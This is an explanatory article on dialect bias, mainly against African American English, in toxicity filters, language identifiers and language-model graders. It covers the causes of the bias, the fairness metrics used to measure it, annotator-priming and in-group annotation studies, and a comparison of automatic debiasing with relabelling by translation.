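# Mitigating dialect and style bias in learned filters and graders

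## How filters and graders learn to penalise dialect and style

Dialect and style bias is the tendency of text-scoring models, both filters and graders, to mark writing down for its variety of language or its form when the content gives no reason to. A filter is a learned model that decides whether to keep, remove or flag a text. Social networks use filters against abuse, schools use them to detect machine-written essays, and companies that build language models use them to choose which web pages to train on. A grader gives a text a score. Graders include automated essay scorers, reward models (models trained on human preferences, whose scores steer a chatbot's training) and language models that developers use to judge other models' answers.

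A dialect is a rule-governed variety of a language tied to a region or community. Most of the research compares African American English (AAE) with mainstream American English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) describes grammatical features of AAE such as habitual *be* ("he be walking to school", for something he does regularly), the missing copula ("she fun") and multiple negation. Style is a looser term that covers length, formatting, register, the phrasing of English learners, and any other aspect of form that can change while the content stays the same.

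*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave "I can't forget you" 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. Detoxify, an open-source scorer, gave them 0.03 and 0.76. Neither sentence is abusive, but one hand-picked pair can't show how often this happens.

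### Three routes to a penalty

These models learn to penalise AAE from their training examples, not from a rule that someone wrote. Developers collect texts, label or score them, and adjust the model until its outputs match those labels or scores.

Some of the bias comes from annotators. Someone who does not know a dialect can mistake a friendly remark for an insult, and the model then learns that mistake. Prejudice makes this worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a finding that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Ignorance seems to matter too, since annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive once Sap and colleagues had told them the likely dialect. Most datasets then keep only the majority label. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Handling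 Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that this makes a post that split five annotators three to two look the same in training as a unanimous one. If the two outvoted annotators are the ones who speak the dialect, the dataset loses the better-informed opinion.

The training data can also hold too few good examples from a group. Abuse makes up no more than 3% of tweets, so people who build toxicity datasets search for it using keywords and known offenders, which can skew the data. In one widely used Twitter dataset, according to Garg and colleagues, two users wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one user wrote about 99% of the racist ones. A model can do well on such data by learning how a few people write. For AAE, the problem is more often that the data contains very little of it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found AAE in as few as 0.007% of the documents in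 some collections of text that developers use to train language models.

Ordinary training does little to make up for this, because it minimises the average error over all examples. Suppose a group supplies 1% of the examples, and the model gets 50% of them wrong but only 5% of the rest. Bringing the group's error rate down to 5% would lower the overall rate only from 5.45% to 5%, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to do it.

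Language identification, often the first filter in a pipeline, is a simple example of a filter that can penalise dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, ran a popular open-source identifier over two sets of tweets. It classed 13.2% of the tweets in AAE-like language as not English, against 7.6% of those in language typical of white neighbourhoods. They also read 300 tweets that this tool and Twitter's own had rejected, and found only 3 that were clearly in another language.

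The remaining route is the definition of quality itself, which can penalise a dialect even when annotators are careful and no data is missing. A developer defines "quality" as likeness to some reference text, such as Wikipedia, and trains a model to distinguish similar text from the rest of the web. The model can work as intended and still score AAE low, because AAE does not read like an encyclopedia. Deas and colleagues found the lowest share of AAE, 0.0009% of documents, in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus strictly filtered for educational text. Better-informed annotators can correct bad labels, but they cannot fix a definition of quality that excludes the dialect, and neither can more data scored by that definition.

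### Identity words are a separate problem

Toxicity filters also flag harmless text because of single words. They misclassify "I am gay" as an attack on gay people because "gay" appears so often in abuse in the training data that the model treats it as evidence of abuse. The same happens with "Muslim". In the test by Resende and colleagues, Perspective gave "You're white" a toxicity score of 0.25 and "You're black" 0.43, a difference unrelated to dialect.

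Bias against identity words is easier to attack than dialect bias, because researchers can list the words. They can then add harmless sentences that contain those words to the training data, or penalise the model during training for relying on them. Garg and colleagues describe several such methods that their developers tested only on identity words. No word list captures a dialect, which also involves grammar and spelling. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared particular terms, the gap between Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets shrank but did not close. The "Unbiased" version of Detoxify still gave "Cant fuhgit you" a toxicity score of 0.53, against 0.02 for the mainstream spelling. Success on identity words is therefore weak evidence that a method will help speakers of a dialect.

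### Inferring a dialect from text

To find out whether a filter treats AAE differently, a researcher needs to know which texts are in AAE, but tweets are not labelled by dialect. Most studies of toxicity filters get these labels from the statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues built.

The researchers started with 2013 tweets tagged with a US location. For each tweet, they looked up the census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the percentages of its residents who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged each percentage over a user's tweets, giving four numbers per user. After cleaning, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

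The model keeps four word-frequency lists, one for each population group, and treats every tweet as a mixture of the four. It goes through the tweets again and again, assigning each word to a list with a probability proportional to

(frequency of the word in list k) × (N_k + α·π_k) / (N + α)

Here N is the number of other words in the tweet, N_k is how many of those currently belong to list k, π_k is the group's share of the user's neighbourhoods, and α is a constant that the researchers set to 10. The neighbourhood thus counts for as much as ten extra words, about the length of an average tweet in their data. The model can still classify a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood as mainstream if its words are typical of mainstream English. It classifies a new text without a location by its words alone.

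The lists do pick up AAE. Of 31 spellings that linguists had already tied to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely under the African American list as under the others. Constructions such as habitual *be* were roughly 9 to 14 times as common in tweets by users whom the model placed firmly in that group. Still, the resulting label is an imperfect measure of a writer's dialect, and a worse one of race. Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" and note that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, therefore call the tweets "black-aligned" and make no claim about who wrote them. The problem remains when a study starts from demographic data. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion detection,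 used such data as a sign that AAE was more likely and gave the same warning.

The labels can be very inaccurate on text from outside Twitter. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE to check web texts that the model had labelled. The annotators found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those at 0.9 or above, so higher probabilities went with worse labels. (Only 120 documents in the whole corpus were in the top band.) Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and names of rappers, which the model could mistake for AAE because it counts words and doesn't account for grammar.

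Such errors can make a measured gap too small or too large. Suppose only 23% of the texts in an "AAE" group contain AAE and the filter handles the rest like any other text. A true gap of 20 percentage points would then be measured as less than 5. The measured gap can be too large if the dialect model treats swear words as signs of AAE and the toxicity filter treats the same words as signs of abuse. Garg and colleagues raise this worry and cite a dataset with race annotated from Twitter profiles, in which two such words were more typical of white authors.

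Studies also differ in how they decide which tweets count as AAE. Davidson and colleagues required an average probability of at least 0.80 across all of a user's tweets. Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, either used the probability itself or assigned each tweet its most probable dialect. "AAE tweets" may therefore refer to rather different sets in different papers. Even a perfect detector of dialect in text would not always show whether the writer speaks AAE. When a linguist annotated 100 stretches of interviews with AAE speakers for De Timmerman and colleagues, 37 contained none of the five grammatical features under study.

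### How to measure the damage and the repair

Accuracy is the share of texts on which a filter decides correctly. It lumps together two kinds of error, and for dialect bias the more telling one is the false positive, a harmless text that the filter flags. For each group g:

false positive rate of g = (harmless texts from g that the filter flags) / (all harmless texts from g)

The false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that the filter misses. Researchers compare this rate and the false positive rate between groups, or add up each group's distance from the overall rate. A total of zero means that the error rate is the same for every group, though it may still be high.

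A few other measures of overall performance recur. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter flags, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. Since AUC depends only on ranking, it can be high within a group even when every harmless text from that group scores far too high, as long as the toxic ones score higher still.

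worst-group accuracy = the lowest, over all groups g, of (correct decisions on g) / (texts from g)

Worst-group accuracy is the figure to look at when a group is small enough to have little effect on the average. In the arithmetic above, it was 50% for the model with about 95% accuracy overall.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves. Of the texts scored 0.8, about 80% should in fact be toxic. To measure the calibration error, one sorts the texts into bins by score and computes

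calibration error = Σ over bins of (share of texts in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share of the bin that is toxic|

If only 60% of one group's posts with a toxicity score of 0.8 are toxic, the scores in that bin are 0.2 too high. This error has to be measured separately for each group, because scores that are too high for one group and too low for another can cancel out in the pooled data.

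For essay scores the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the grader's scores with a human's:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij·O_ij) / (Σ w_ij·E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

O_ij is the share of essays to which the human gave i and the grader gave j. E_ij is the share expected if the two scored independently, each with their usual spread of marks, and K is the number of points on the scale. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On a five-point scale, a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as one of a single point. Because small disagreements add little to the penalty, a grader that takes one point off every essay from a small group can keep a high kappa overall.

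### When the test labels share the error

All of these measures except the comparison of raw scores need correct labels, and usually the people who labelled the training data also labelled the test data. Suppose two groups of writers, A and B, have 900 harmless posts each, and annotators wrongly mark 90 of A's posts as toxic but label everything else correctly. A model that learns these labels perfectly flags those 90 posts, so its actual false positive rate is 90/900, or 10%, for A and zero for B. On a test set labelled in the same way, it scores 100%.

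Now let someone repair the model completely, so that it passes all 1,800 posts.

| | Accuracy on the annotators' labels | Worst-group accuracy on those labels | True accuracy | True false positive rate, group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that learns the labels | 100% | 100% | 95% | 10% |
| Repaired model | 95% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Correcting a model's bias can look like a loss of accuracy. Breaking the results down by group does not help, and worst-group accuracy exaggerates the apparent damage. The false positive rate misses the problem entirely. By the annotators' labels, group A has only 810 harmless posts. The biased model flags none of them, and its measured false positive rate is 0% for both groups. The accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell whether a fall from 100% to 95% reflects a correction or a worse model.

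In some tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is in English, the right answer is hardly in dispute. Blodgett and colleagues made a real gain on this task by letting their dialect model overrule the language identifier when it rejected a tweet that looked very much like American English of any kind. The share of strongly AAE-like tweets recognised as English rose from 80.1% to 99.5%, and the share of white-aligned tweets rose from 96.8% to 99.9%.

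Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, knew of no dataset labelled for both toxicity and African American English. They took a sample of 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, assumed that all of them were harmless, and counted every flag as a false positive. Because abuse is rare, this assumption adds little error. If 3% of the tweets were abusive, a flawless filter would have a measured false positive rate of 3%. But a filter that flags nothing would get a perfect score, so a second test must check that the filter still catches abuse.

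### Scoring the same content in two dialects

Paired testing does not rely on labels. The researcher scores the same message in two dialects and compares the scores. The difference should be zero, whatever the correct score is. The idea comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, calling the method matched guise probing. They used texts with matched meanings, which give more control, and also unmatched texts, which preserve the real link between a dialect and what people talk about in it.

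Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three language models on 2,019 pairs. Each pair consisted of a tweet that the model of Blodgett and colleagues placed in AAE with 99.9% confidence and a mainstream version by a paid translator. With s for the score, two averages over the N pairs are useful:

mean signed gap = (1/N) Σ (s_mainstream − s_AAE)

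mean absolute gap = (1/N) Σ |s_mainstream − s_AAE|

If one pair differs by +0.3 and another by −0.3, the signed gap is zero although the model scored the two versions differently in both pairs. The absolute gap is 0.3, but it does not show which dialect the model favours, and random variation in the scores inflates it. Evaluators need both gaps to tell a consistent penalty from noise. Kondapally and colleagues also found that the bias generally grew when a model rated the two versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference rose by 52% on average. A grader that looks fair on single texts may therefore still be unfair when choosing between two.

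The test depends on how well its pairs represent real dialect, so a fix that passes on machine-made dialect could fail on dialect that people write. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin with 260 sentences that a language model rendered and two native speakers checked, so the dialect being tested is partly the model's version of it. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which AAE features inserted by rule lowered models' reasoning scores considerably less than human rewrites of the same questions did.

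A model that appears to penalise dialect may instead be reacting to unusual spelling. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, controls for this by adding prompts with typing errors, chosen to shift the model's internal representation of the text about as far as the dialect does. It treats an effect as dialect bias only to the extent that the typos do not reproduce it.

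Equal scores are the right target only if both versions deserve the same judgement. Garg and colleagues call this assumption flawed, because some words are acceptable from a Black speaker but not from others. Their objection has no force for "Cant fuhgit you", but it is strong for a reclaimed slur, where equal scores would not show whether the filter was right.

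## Showing annotators the writer's likely dialect

Whether a reclaimed slur is abusive depends on who is writing, but people who label tweets for toxicity usually see only the text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether annotators would call fewer AAE tweets offensive if they were told a tweet's probable dialect or its author's probable race.

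### The labels before the fix

The researchers analysed two widely used datasets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They used the model of Blodgett and colleagues to estimate the probability that each tweet was in AAE, then correlated that probability with the labels. The correlation with "offensive" was 0.42 in the first dataset, which had 24,783 tweets, and the correlation with "abusive" was 0.36 in the second, which had 99,996. Most of the correlations persisted when the researchers excluded the tweets containing any one word. The exception was "hateful" in the second dataset, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they excluded tweets containing a reclaimed racial slur.

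A correlation doesn't prove that annotators mislabelled anything. The tweets in the first dataset came from a search for terms on an online list of hate speech, which could itself bring in AAE tweets with more swearing than usual. Still, filters trained on these labels treated the two dialects very differently. The filter trained on the first dataset flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the non-offensive white-aligned ones. The test labels came from the same annotators, so these rates can leave out some wrongly flagged tweets.

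### What the annotators saw

Sap and colleagues sampled 1,351 tweets across both datasets, covering the different dialects and toxicity labels. For each of three conditions, they recruited a separate group of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and collected five annotations per tweet. About three quarters of the workers were white.

In the control condition, 110 workers saw "A Twitter user tweeted:" and then the tweet. In the dialect condition, 143 workers saw the same text, followed by "which our AI system thinks is in African American English." In the race condition, 81 workers saw "A Twitter user that is likely Black/African American tweeted:", although the system had only guessed the race from the dialect. Workers in the last two groups could tick a box if the guess seemed wrong. They also read a note that certain words "are usually less toxic when used by a minority", with a reclaimed slur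 and the suffix "-ass" as examples.

Everyone then answered two questions with yes, maybe or no: "Does this post seem offensive/disrespectful to you?" and "Could this post be considered offensive/disrespectful to anyone?" The answers for AAE tweets were as follows.

| | Control | Dialect shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
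| Offensive to anyone: no | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to you: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Offensive to you: no | 60.6% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

To test the differences, the researchers counted yes as 1, maybe as 0.5 and no as 0. On the "anyone" question the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both primed conditions, with p well below 0.001. On the "you" question it fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when workers saw the race, an equally significant drop. When they saw only the dialect, it fell to about 0.30, which was not significant.

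Priming thus removed between a fifth and a third of the "yes" answers to the "anyone" question. The choice of question mattered more. Without priming, 42.5% of answers called an AAE tweet offensive to anyone, and only 26.9% called it offensive to the worker. The "you" question isn't necessarily fairer, because it may lower the rate for every dialect. Priming may do the same, and the published results don't show how far it narrowed the gap between dialects because they cover only AAE tweets.

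### Better informed, or just reluctant?

Priming could work by telling annotators whose norms to apply. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday", yet Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. The dialect label prompts an annotator who doesn't know the construction to reconsider.

Workers may instead have become reluctant to flag anything by a Black author. Sap and colleagues note that people's wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers. Their instructions add to this concern, because the worked examples in the race condition included two tweets by Black authors, both labelled "not toxic", while most of the examples by white authors were labelled "toxic". A worker could have picked up the rule "Black author, so not toxic" without learning anything about AAE.

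The answers themselves are only weak evidence of the annotators' motives. On the "anyone" question, the race label worked no better on average than the dialect label, which counts against reluctance to criticise Black authors as the whole explanation. But the race label increased the "maybe" answers, while the dialect label increased only the "no" answers, and on the "you" question only the race label had a significant effect. That looks a little like hedging, though the two conditions also had different instructions.

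Settling this would require separate results for harmless and abusive AAE tweets, which the study doesn't give. Suppose 20 of every 100 AAE tweets are abusive, and unprimed workers flag all 20 plus 22.5 harmless ones. If the dialect label only clears up misunderstandings, workers still flag the 20 abusive tweets but only 13.1 harmless ones. If it makes them 22% less willing to flag anything, they flag 15.6 abusive tweets and 17.5 harmless ones. The share of "yes" answers falls from 42.5% to 33.1% in both cases, but in the second, workers miss more than a fifth of the abuse, much of which may be aimed at other Black users.

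The researchers also did not train a classifier on the primed labels, so they measured how priming changed annotators' answers but not how it would change a filter's false positive rate. Workers agreed on 76% of pairs for "anyone" (kappa 0.48) and 74% for "you" (kappa 0.30). The researchers don't report agreement separately for each condition, so it is unclear whether priming made the labels more consistent.

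Adding priming to a new annotation project requires little more than a dialect detector and a few lines of instructions. However, the detector's mistakes can affect the labels. If it wrongly classifies an outsider's tweet as AAE, the on-screen note may lead workers to excuse a slur they would otherwise have flagged. An old dataset has to be labelled again, which takes half a million judgements for 100,000 tweets at five annotations each. This explains the appeal of the machine relabelling that Zhou and colleagues later tried.

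### Annotators from the community

There is surprisingly little evidence that hiring annotators who speak AAE helps, though it seems a natural fix if the problem is that other annotators don't understand the dialect.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States, 13% of them Black and 85% white, to rate 15 posts. Five of the posts were in AAE and contained no swearing. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these five (the gap was 0.14 standard deviations). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE. Two Black annotators, two white conservatives and two white liberals rated each post, and again the annotators' race made no detectable difference to their ratings of AAE.

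Annotators' attitudes made a small difference to how they rated AAE posts. In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate these posts as racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. They were less likely to rate posts with anti-Black content as racist, and that correlation, −0.57, accounts for about a third of the variation. Choosing annotators by their attitudes would therefore help a filter catch anti-Black abuse far more than it would protect AAE. In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the effect was largest for posts containing a reclaimed slur.

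These results don't rule out a benefit from in-group annotators. Five mild posts leave little room for disagreement, and the researchers compared annotators by race, not by whether they spoke AAE. They recommend including annotators who speak the dialect or know that its typical words are not toxic in themselves.

The largest of these experiments had less to do with dialect. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) used 25,500 comments from news sites, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Three pools of raters each gave every comment five ratings: African Americans, LGBTQ Americans, and a control pool of people who were neither.

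The African American pool was no more lenient overall. It was about as likely as the control pool to call a comment toxic, somewhat less likely to call one an insult, and clearly more likely to see a threat (the control pool's odds were 0.71 times as high). But the two pools' mean toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of the comments, with disagreement in both directions. One sarcastic remark was about someone being "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All five control raters found it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. The reverse happened with a comment that noted that a killer was black and his victims white, and ended "Jus' sayin'".

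Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's labels, which the priming study had not done. The model trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control model on a test set of news comments, with an AUC of 0.914 against 0.903, but worse on HateCheck, a benchmark for hate speech filters, with 0.709 against 0.746. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did worse than the control on the news comments, with 0.869, and better on HateCheck, with 0.792. These figures are hard to interpret because specialised pools had not labelled either test set, so a better model could still score worse.

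In-group annotation is also expensive. Using three pools of raters takes 15 ratings per comment instead of five, and a contractor had to screen the raters and sort them by identity. The raters also have to read attacks on people like themselves. To reduce this exposure, the researchers limited comments with a Perspective score above 0.6 to 30% of the sample.

### When the author's identity changes the answer

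A study of slurs gives the strongest reason to tell annotators something about the author. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets in which non-binary users used a slur without apparent malice, and made versions of each with different LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting texts, with two assigned to each. Each annotator judged a text twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author did not.

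In-group annotators marked 15.5% of the texts as harmful when told the author was an insider and 82.4% when told the author was an outsider. The words were the same, so no label based on the text alone could have been right in both cases. The annotators did not find the task confusing. They agreed on 83% of texts for insider authors (kappa 0.80), though only 69.5% for outsider authors (kappa 0.60).

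The 15.5% matters for the worry about reluctance because an annotator or filter that excused every insider would miss all of the harmful posts insiders wrote, often leaving members of the same community unprotected. Insiders' posts were more often harmful when they used the slur as a label for somebody else.

### Keeping the disagreement

An alternative to the usual majority vote is to train on the share of annotators who called a text toxic, as Goyal and colleagues did. Write p for this share and q for the model's score. A common training loss for one text is

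loss = −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

and it is smallest when q = p. For a post that three of five annotators call toxic, p is then 0.6 instead of the 1 that a majority vote would give, and the model learns that the post is contested.

That keeps some of the information, but annotators who know better can still be outvoted. If one annotator in eight speaks AAE and only that one recognises that a tweet is harmless, p is still 0.875, and most filters would flag the tweet. The share also doesn't show who disagreed. For the "not brown enough" comment, pooling the five control raters with the five African American raters gives p = 0.5, the same as if both groups had been evenly split.

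A model can preserve that difference only by predicting each group's or each annotator's answer separately. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues recommend work on this approach and advise dataset makers to publish annotators' demographics and attitudes with the labels. Separate predictions need more data, since five ratings from a group can show the share who gave a particular answer only to the nearest fifth. When the groups' predictions conflict, someone also has to choose whose answer determines whether the post is removed, because no loss function can make that choice. Sap and colleagues treat this as an open question.

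### Giving language models the same context

Language models now do much of the labelling that crowdworkers used to do, and they show the same bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 pairs of messages with the same content in AAE and in mainstream American English. Eighteen of the models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and all 19 rated them angrier. The average gap in toxicity labels across all 19 models was 9 percentage points.

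Priming a model takes only an extra line in the prompt, but it has had limited success. When Dorn and colleagues told GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral that a post's writer belonged to the group in question, none got an F1 above 0.39 on such posts. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised this to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for Llama 2, but didn't help Mistral. Precision never got above 0.40, so at least six in ten flags on these posts were still wrong. All three models are old, and newer ones may use the context better.

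A label can also change verdicts for no good reason. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" in front of 3,000 sentences and counted how often a model changed its verdict on whether the sentence was hateful. When the phrase named an African-American speaker, Llama-3-8B changed 24.0% of its verdicts and GPT-4-turbo changed 2.3%. When the sentences were instead rewritten in an African-American dialect, the figures were 14.4% for Llama-3-8B and 8.5% for GPT-4-turbo. Some changes may be right, for example where the sentence contains a reclaimed slur, and the totals don't show whether the models became harsher or more lenient.

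Work on German suggests that language models can become harsher when told a writer's dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) had ten models match two writers to adjectives and to choices such as jobs. Some prompts showed a passage in dialect and one in standard German, while others only stated that a writer used a dialect such as Alemannic. Naming the dialect produced more bias than showing it. This is a reason for caution about dialect labels in prompts, but the tasks concerned character rather than toxicity, so the study didn't measure how such labels affect a toxicity filter.

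Explicit cues to race can also bias a model in favor of Black people. All 19 of Törnberg's models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names in otherwise identical texts, by 3 percentage points on average. The same models rated writers of AAE as less hireable, by 30 points. He suggests that developers trained the models to avoid the kind of discrimination that auditors look for, and that this training overcorrected. A model that sees "the author is likely African American" in its prompt might then judge the author more leniently without understanding the dialect any better. The human annotators of 2019 may have done the same. Anyone who adds such a label should test it on abusive AAE posts as well as harmless ones.

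## Relabelling tweets against automatic debiasing

Relabelling an old dataset, with or without the priming that Sap and colleagues tried, takes hundreds of thousands of human judgements. It is cheaper to keep the labels and train the filter to rely less on dialect, or to have a machine correct the labels. Zhou and colleagues compared these two approaches in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They used the dataset that Founta and colleagues published in 2018, the larger of the two Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues had analysed. It contains about 86,000 tweets, excluding spam.

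The choice between relabelling and automatic debiasing depends on what is wrong with the data. If the labels are right but AAE is common among the abusive tweets because of how the researchers searched for them, the filter learns to use dialect as a shortcut for predicting toxicity, and a better training method might prevent that. But if annotators labelled harmless AAE tweets as toxic, a filter has to repeat their mistakes to fit the data, and a method that takes the labels as given cannot detect those mistakes.

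### Debiasing with the labels left alone

Learned-Mixin uses a second, deliberately crude model to absorb the dialect signal. This bias-only model predicts toxicity from nothing but a tweet's inferred dialect. The main filter then trains alongside it, with their outputs combined:

combined probability of label c ∝ m(c) × b(c)^g

Here m(c) is the main filter's probability for the label, b(c) is the bias-only model's, and g is a weight that the filter learns to set for each tweet. Training minimises the error of the combined probability. Afterwards the developer discards the bias-only model and uses m alone.

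Suppose annotators labelled 70 of 100 AAE tweets toxic, so b is 0.7 for all of them, and the main filter still predicts 0.5. In ordinary training, each tweet pushes the filter's score towards its label by the difference between label and prediction. The 70 toxic tweets push it up by 0.5 each and the 30 harmless ones push it down by 0.5 each, for a net upward push of 20. With Learned-Mixin and g = 1, the combined prediction is already 0.7, so the toxic tweets push up by only 0.3 each and the harmless ones push down by 0.7 each. The net push is 70 × 0.3 − 30 × 0.7 = 0, so these tweets don't train the main filter to associate AAE with toxicity.

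However, the filter still has to separate the 70 tweets from the 30. If 15 of the 70 are harmless tweets that annotators misread, the best way to fit them may be to penalise the AAE expressions that misled the annotators. The filter can also learn a g close to zero, which switches off the bias-only model and brings the shortcut back.

AFLite and DataMaps discard training examples instead, and neither needs to know a tweet's dialect. AFLite converts each tweet into a list of numbers and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. It then removes the tweets that these classifiers most often get right without having trained on them, and repeats this until a third of the data is left. The reasoning is that a simple classifier that gets a tweet right is probably relying on a shortcut.

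DataMaps needs only one training run. After each of E passes through the data, the developer records p_e, the probability that the model gives to the tweet's own label, and computes two numbers for each tweet:

confidence = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability = standard deviation of p_e over the E passes

Tweets with high confidence and low variability count as easy, those with low confidence as hard, and those with high variability as ambiguous. The DataMaps-Hard version trains a new filter on the hardest third of the tweets.

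DataMaps-Hard can weaken a dialect shortcut by keeping the training tweets that a model finds hard. Once a model has linked African American English (AAE) with toxicity, it finds AAE tweets labelled toxic easy, so the filter tends to remove them and keep the harder AAE tweets labelled harmless. But a tweet can also be hard because its label is wrong, and DataMaps-Hard keeps such tweets without correcting their labels.

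### Relabelling by translation

Perspective's very different scores for "I saw his ass yesterday" and its mainstream equivalent suggest a way to find bad labels. If a tweet looks toxic only until someone puts it into mainstream English, the dialect was probably the problem. Zhou and colleagues turned this into an automatic procedure:

1. Use the dialect model to find AAE tweets that annotators labelled toxic.
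2. Have GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, rewrite each one in mainstream English.
3. Run a toxicity classifier on the rewrite.
4. If the classifier finds the rewrite harmless, change the original tweet's label to harmless.
5. Train a new filter on the original tweets with the corrected labels.

The procedure changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets (11.5%). One common complaint about translation, made in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), is that translating a user's AAE before processing it erases the dialect. The new filter avoids this problem because it never handles translated text. The translation is used only to choose labels, and the filter still trains on AAE.

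### The results on AAE tweets

| Filter | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Share of the baseline rate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (original labels, ordinary training) | 16.84% | – |
| Learned-Mixin | 16.07% | 5% |
| DataMaps-Hard | 13.71% | 19% |
| Relabelling | 12.69% | 25% |

Learned-Mixin, the only automatic method that targets dialect directly, did very little to reduce dialect bias. DataMaps-Hard did much better while training on a third of the data. Relabelling beat both, though the resulting filter still flagged about one in eight of the AAE tweets that annotators had called harmless. Relabelling also lowered F1 from 92.33 to 91.64.

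That drop may not mean the filter got worse, since the test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels. The 954 changed tweets make up at least 1.1% of the training data. If the annotators misread a similar share of the test set, a filter that correctly passes those tweets could see its F1 fall by 0.69 for that reason alone. The filter could also have begun to miss real abuse. F1 would fall in either case, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

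For the same reason, the false positive rate leaves out the misread tweets that relabelling is meant to correct. It measures only a side effect, which is that a filter trained on fewer AAE tweets labelled toxic is more lenient towards other AAE tweets too. Flipping 954 toxic labels on AAE tweets at random would probably produce some of the same drop in the rate, and would be a good control for how much the translation step contributes.

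### A second test on authors' own race

In the other test, Zhou and colleagues ran their filters on tweets by people who had reported their own race. For each filter, they subtracted the percentage of white authors' tweets it flagged from the percentage of Black authors' tweets it flagged. This required neither toxicity labels nor inferred dialect.

| Filter | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Gap in flagging between Black and white authors |
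|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.84% | 5.37 points |
| DataMaps-Hard | 13.71% | 5.31 points |
| Relabelling | 12.69% | 3.67 points |

DataMaps-Hard scored nearly as well as relabelling on the dialect measure, but it left the gap between authors almost unchanged, while relabelling reduced that gap by about a third.

A method can lower the false positive rate on AAE tweets by making a filter more lenient towards everyone. If a filter used to flag 12% of Black authors' tweets and 7% of white authors', and now flags 11% and 6%, fewer harmless AAE tweets get flagged, but the gap is still five points. The false positive rate for a single dialect can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because it includes no comparison group.

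Many tweets by Black authors are also not in AAE, so flagging AAE less often has a limited effect on the gap in flagging rates between Black and white authors. Suppose that AAE makes up 20% of Black authors' tweets and 2% of white authors'. If a filter flags AAE three percentage points less often and other tweets at the same rate as before, the gap shrinks by 0.20 × 3 − 0.02 × 3, or about half a percentage point. The rest of the gap may come from topics, names or features of Black authors' writing that the dialect model doesn't recognise.

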